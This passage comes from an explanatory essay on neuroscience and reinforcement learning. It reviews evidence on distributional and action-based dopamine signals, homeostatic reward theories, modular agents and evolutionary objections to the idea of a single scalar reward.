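A channel that weights positive and negative errors equally settles at the average reward, 0.5. One that weights positive errors three times as heavily settles at 0.75, and one with the opposite weights settles at 0.25. A reward of 0.6 would produce a negative error in the 0.75 channel and a positive error in the 0.25 channel. Together, many such channels describe the whole distribution of possible rewards.

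Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings of single dopamine neurons in mice. In one task, mice received one of seven volumes of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When they received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. In the animal with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired significantly above and 5 significantly below, so differences between animals can't fully explain the split. Neurons that responded more steeply to better-than-expected rewards also tended to need a larger reward before their firing rose, as the theory predicts.

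In a second task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. In 10 of 31 neurons, the response to the 50% smell was significantly closer to the 90% response than it was in the average neuron, and in 9 it was significantly closer to the 10% response. Chance alone would produce about three such neurons in total. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) found a similar pattern in single neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates.

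These results contradict the idea of a single prediction, but the reward is still a scalar. Every channel predicts the same quantity on the same scale. An animal could still choose by the average, or it could use the extra information to choose by the worst likely outcome. The recordings don't show which the mice did.

### Learning to repeat an action

Some dopamine doesn't seem to concern reward at all, which is a more serious challenge. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of one of dopamine's main targets.

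Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, but didn't respond to unexpectedly large or small rewards. The response shrank as the mouse learned the task and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar tone with white noise. They conclude that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it. If a tone predicts a left turn with a probability of 0.7 and the mouse turns left, the error is 0.3.

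To test whether this signal drives learning, the researchers triggered dopamine release in the region as mice made a choice after certain tones. Over a session, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice. Releasing dopamine when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice did not prefer places where they had received the stimulation. Mice without dopamine neurons projecting to this region learned more slowly and less well.

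The same subtraction occurs in supervised learning. When the photograph program gave "cat" a probability of 0.2 and the label was "cat", the update to the cat score was $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The tail of the striatum would in effect be doing a kind of behavioural cloning, with the mouse's own actions as the labels.

A learner that only repeats its own past choices can't develop a good policy from nothing. If a mouse turns left 70% of the time, its error for "left" is +0.3 on those trials and −0.7 on the others, which averages to zero. In the researchers' simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random. One with only reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both learned it faster. Experiments in real mice fit these results, since switching off the region's output neurons consistently affected choices only once the mice were right more than about 65%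 of the time.

This finding contradicts the claim that dopamine carries one scalar for reward, because the second signal isn't a share of the first. The second signal is still a training score, but it contains no goal of its own. The result calls for caution because the researchers excluded eight mice whose recordings did respond to reward. They thought the probes had probably missed the region, and used microscopy to check this in six of the mice. A stricter test would choose recordings by probe position alone.

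Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found another signal that reward doesn't explain. Their rats learned that one neutral cue followed another before either was linked to reward. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the second cue. An error about reward should be zero when nothing valuable is at stake, so these signals also seem to carry information about what will happen, not just how good it will be.

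### Needs with set points

None of these recordings explains why water is rewarding. According to homeostatic theories, the body has set points, such as a normal temperature and a normal level of water in the blood, and whatever brings the body closer to them is rewarding. A drink is therefore much more rewarding to a thirsty animal than to one that has just drunk. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) builds this idea into a model of the circuits that dopamine acts on, and reproduces recordings in which the dopamine response changed with an animal's physiological state.

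A single function can combine several set points into one goal. In the theory Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2014, a drive function $D$ measures the body's combined distance from all its set points, and the reward is the fall in $D$.

Suppose the drive $D$ is the sum of the squared deficits, and an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 short of food. Its drive is $9 + 1 = 10$. A unit of water reduces this to $4 + 1 = 5$, a reward of 5, while a unit of food reduces it to 9, a reward of 1, so the animal should drink. After three drinks its water is at the set point, and a fourth would raise the drive from 1 to 2, a reward of −1. This is the same kind of preference as wanting exactly one coffee, and the reward is Markov as long as the state includes the animal's water and food levels.

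Adding up these rewards over time gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

The animal can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so maximising the return means keeping its drive low from then on, with the near future counting most. This homeostatic goal therefore has an equivalent reward. The drive function also determines how much hunger an animal should accept to relieve a given amount of thirst, so testing the theory requires evidence about both these trade-offs and the set points.

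### Several learners in one body

An animal may learn better by keeping its needs separate, even if one scalar can describe them all. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, Zack Dulberg, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that had to keep several bodily variables in balance. Some agents had a separate subagent for each need, and others used a single learner for all of them. The modular agents met their needs much better overall.

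A plausible reason is that competing needs keep behaviour varied. When thirst takes an agent to a new place, its hunger module can learn whether there is food there. A module that tracks only water also has a simpler prediction to learn. But the researchers had to judge the agents by a common standard to say that one met its overall needs better than another. The result supports training with several scores, but it does not show that some goals cannot be expressed as a scalar.

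The agent must also turn the modules' separate scores into one action, and the obvious method, adding them up, can go wrong. Suppose food lies one step to the left and water one step to the right, each is worth 1, and taking either makes the other disappear. With a discount of 0.9, the food module values going left at 1, going right at 0 and waiting at 0.9. Its estimate for waiting is that high because it assumes the agent will go left on the next step. The water module's estimate assumes the agent will go right, so its values for left and right are swapped. Going left or right then scores 1 in total and waiting scores 1.8, so the agent waits forever. A single learner that predicted the combined reward would learn that waiting forever earns no reward.

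### The songbird's two rewards

Byrnes makes a different case for separate rewards in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues. A young songbird has to learn to sing, and its brain can judge how good its song sounds. The bird must also decide how to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and it needs practice most when it sings badly. Rewarding good singing would give a poor singer little reason to practise, while rewarding bad singing would make the bird practise but learn to sing badly.

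Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem either, because a bird that improves slowly would get little reward for practising and might give up too soon. Byrnes's solution is to send different rewards to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for better singing, and the part that chooses activities gets more reward for practising while the song is still poor. Citing work by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg, he reports that songbirds evolved this solution. Goldberg's group has also recorded dopamine neurons in singing birds and found signals that track errors in the song. According to The Transmitter, when a potential mate responds to a male's song, those neurons stop responding to his singing and respond to her call.

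Byrnes adds that some parts of the brain should not learn from the main reward at all. He imagines a camper who wakes to see a huge spider running towards him. If every connection in his brain changed to make such a bad experience less likely, he might stop camping there, but he might also stop recognising spiders. Perception has to learn from whether its predictions are accurate, even when they are unwelcome.

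A single reward for singing well as an adult and staying fed would rank the songbird's possible lives sensibly, and a bird that could plan months ahead might learn from it. A real bird can't plan that far ahead, so it needs rewards that work sooner. Byrnes objects that Silver and colleagues don't separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. He considers it trivially true that evolution, treated as maximising reproductive success, can produce intelligence, but mostly false that animals develop intelligence by learning from one reward during their lives.

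### An evolutionary objection

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes two processes behind evolutionary adaptation, one that improves fitness and another that keeps producing new forms without a fixed objective. Hamidi and Deacon develop criticisms made by Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, and argue that living things break two of the axioms that a Markov reward requires.

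The first is completeness. Evolution keeps producing species that survive in different ways, and there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. A defender of reward can agree, because the axiom applies to the preferences of one agent, and a grasshopper can still rank two meals.

Their argument about independence is stronger. They accept that a fixed drive function turns several drives into one scalar, and that the state can record any context that changes the weights. But they argue that many drives are conditions to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise, because crossing some bodily limits is lethal. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average daily risk of death at or below 5%. A meadow offers 8 units of food with a 10% risk, a wood offers 2 units with no risk, and a burrow offers neither food nor risk. The animal prefers the wood because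 the meadow exceeds the limit. But if it must spend a random half of its days in the burrow, the meadow averages 4 units at a 5% risk and the wood only 1 unit, so the animal now prefers the meadow, a reversal that independence doesn't allow.

The animal's best plan is to toss a coin each day between meadow and wood, which gives an average of 5 units of food at a 5% risk of death. A scalar reward that counts death as a loss of 60 units makes the meadow worth $8 - 6 = 2$, the same as the wood. The coin toss is then optimal, but so is going to the meadow every day, which breaks the risk limit. Whether this matters for biology depends on whether any animal has such a sharp limit on its average risk, or just becomes more reluctant as the danger grows, which a penalty can express.

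Hamidi and Deacon also cite the feature-specific dopamine signals as a challenge to scalar reward. This argument is weaker, because in Daw and Witten's model those signals add up to a scalar.

Hamidi and Deacon's larger question is where goals come from. Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, homeostatic theories trace it to set points, and biologists trace the set points to evolution, which already requires something that survives and reproduces. Hamidi and Deacon look for the origin of goals in chemical processes that maintain and rebuild the conditions for their own existence. They acknowledge they haven't shown how such a process would work in a brain.

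### What recordings leave open

Even a perfect recording of the prediction error wouldn't identify the reward behind it. Take the recipe for changing a reward without changing the best policies, which adds $\gamma\psi(s') - \psi(s)$ to each reward. It lowers the value of every state by $\psi$, so the new prediction error is

$$r + \gamma\psi(s') - \psi(s) + \gamma\left[v(s') - \psi(s')\right] - \left[v(s) - \psi(s)\right] = r + \gamma v(s') - v(s),$$

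which is the old one. For the trained monkeys, a reward of 1 for juice produces the same errors as a reward of 1 for the light, 0 for the juice that follows it and −1 if the juice fails to come. The recordings from before training rule out the second reward only if the monkeys began with neutral expectations.

Researchers disagree about whether the signal is a reward prediction error. Vijay Namboodiri's group proposes that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. When mice repeatedly received unexpected sugar, the classic model predicted that the dopamine response would shrink, but the group found that it grew. Joe Paton told The Transmitter that other versions of the classic model can explain most of these data. Namboodiri answers that different experiments then need different versions, and warns that a theory this flexible could fit anything.

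Finding a scalar signal in the brain also wouldn't show that the animal's behaviour as a whole maximises a scalar. Learning from action prediction errors could make a mouse keep going to a port for a drink it no longer wants, because the habit doesn't depend on the drink's current value. Conversely, behaviour can maximise a scalar that no single neuron carries, as in the feature-specific model.

Laboratory tasks also cover only part of behaviour. According to Sensorimotor AI, most participants at the final session of the debate series in Berkeley guessed that standard reinforcement learning explains 10% to 20% of what animals do. Adam Lowet, who defended reinforcement learning there, gave a similar figure, partly because the brain structures most associated with it make up only about 1.5% of the human brain's volume. Eli Sennesh gave a reason to take these guesses seriously. An experimenter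 who trains a monkey to look left or right for juice has already chosen the monkey's goal, and tends to dismiss anything else it does as misbehaviour. Lowet agreed that this is a problem and said that nobody has yet designed an experiment for studying how animals choose their own goals.
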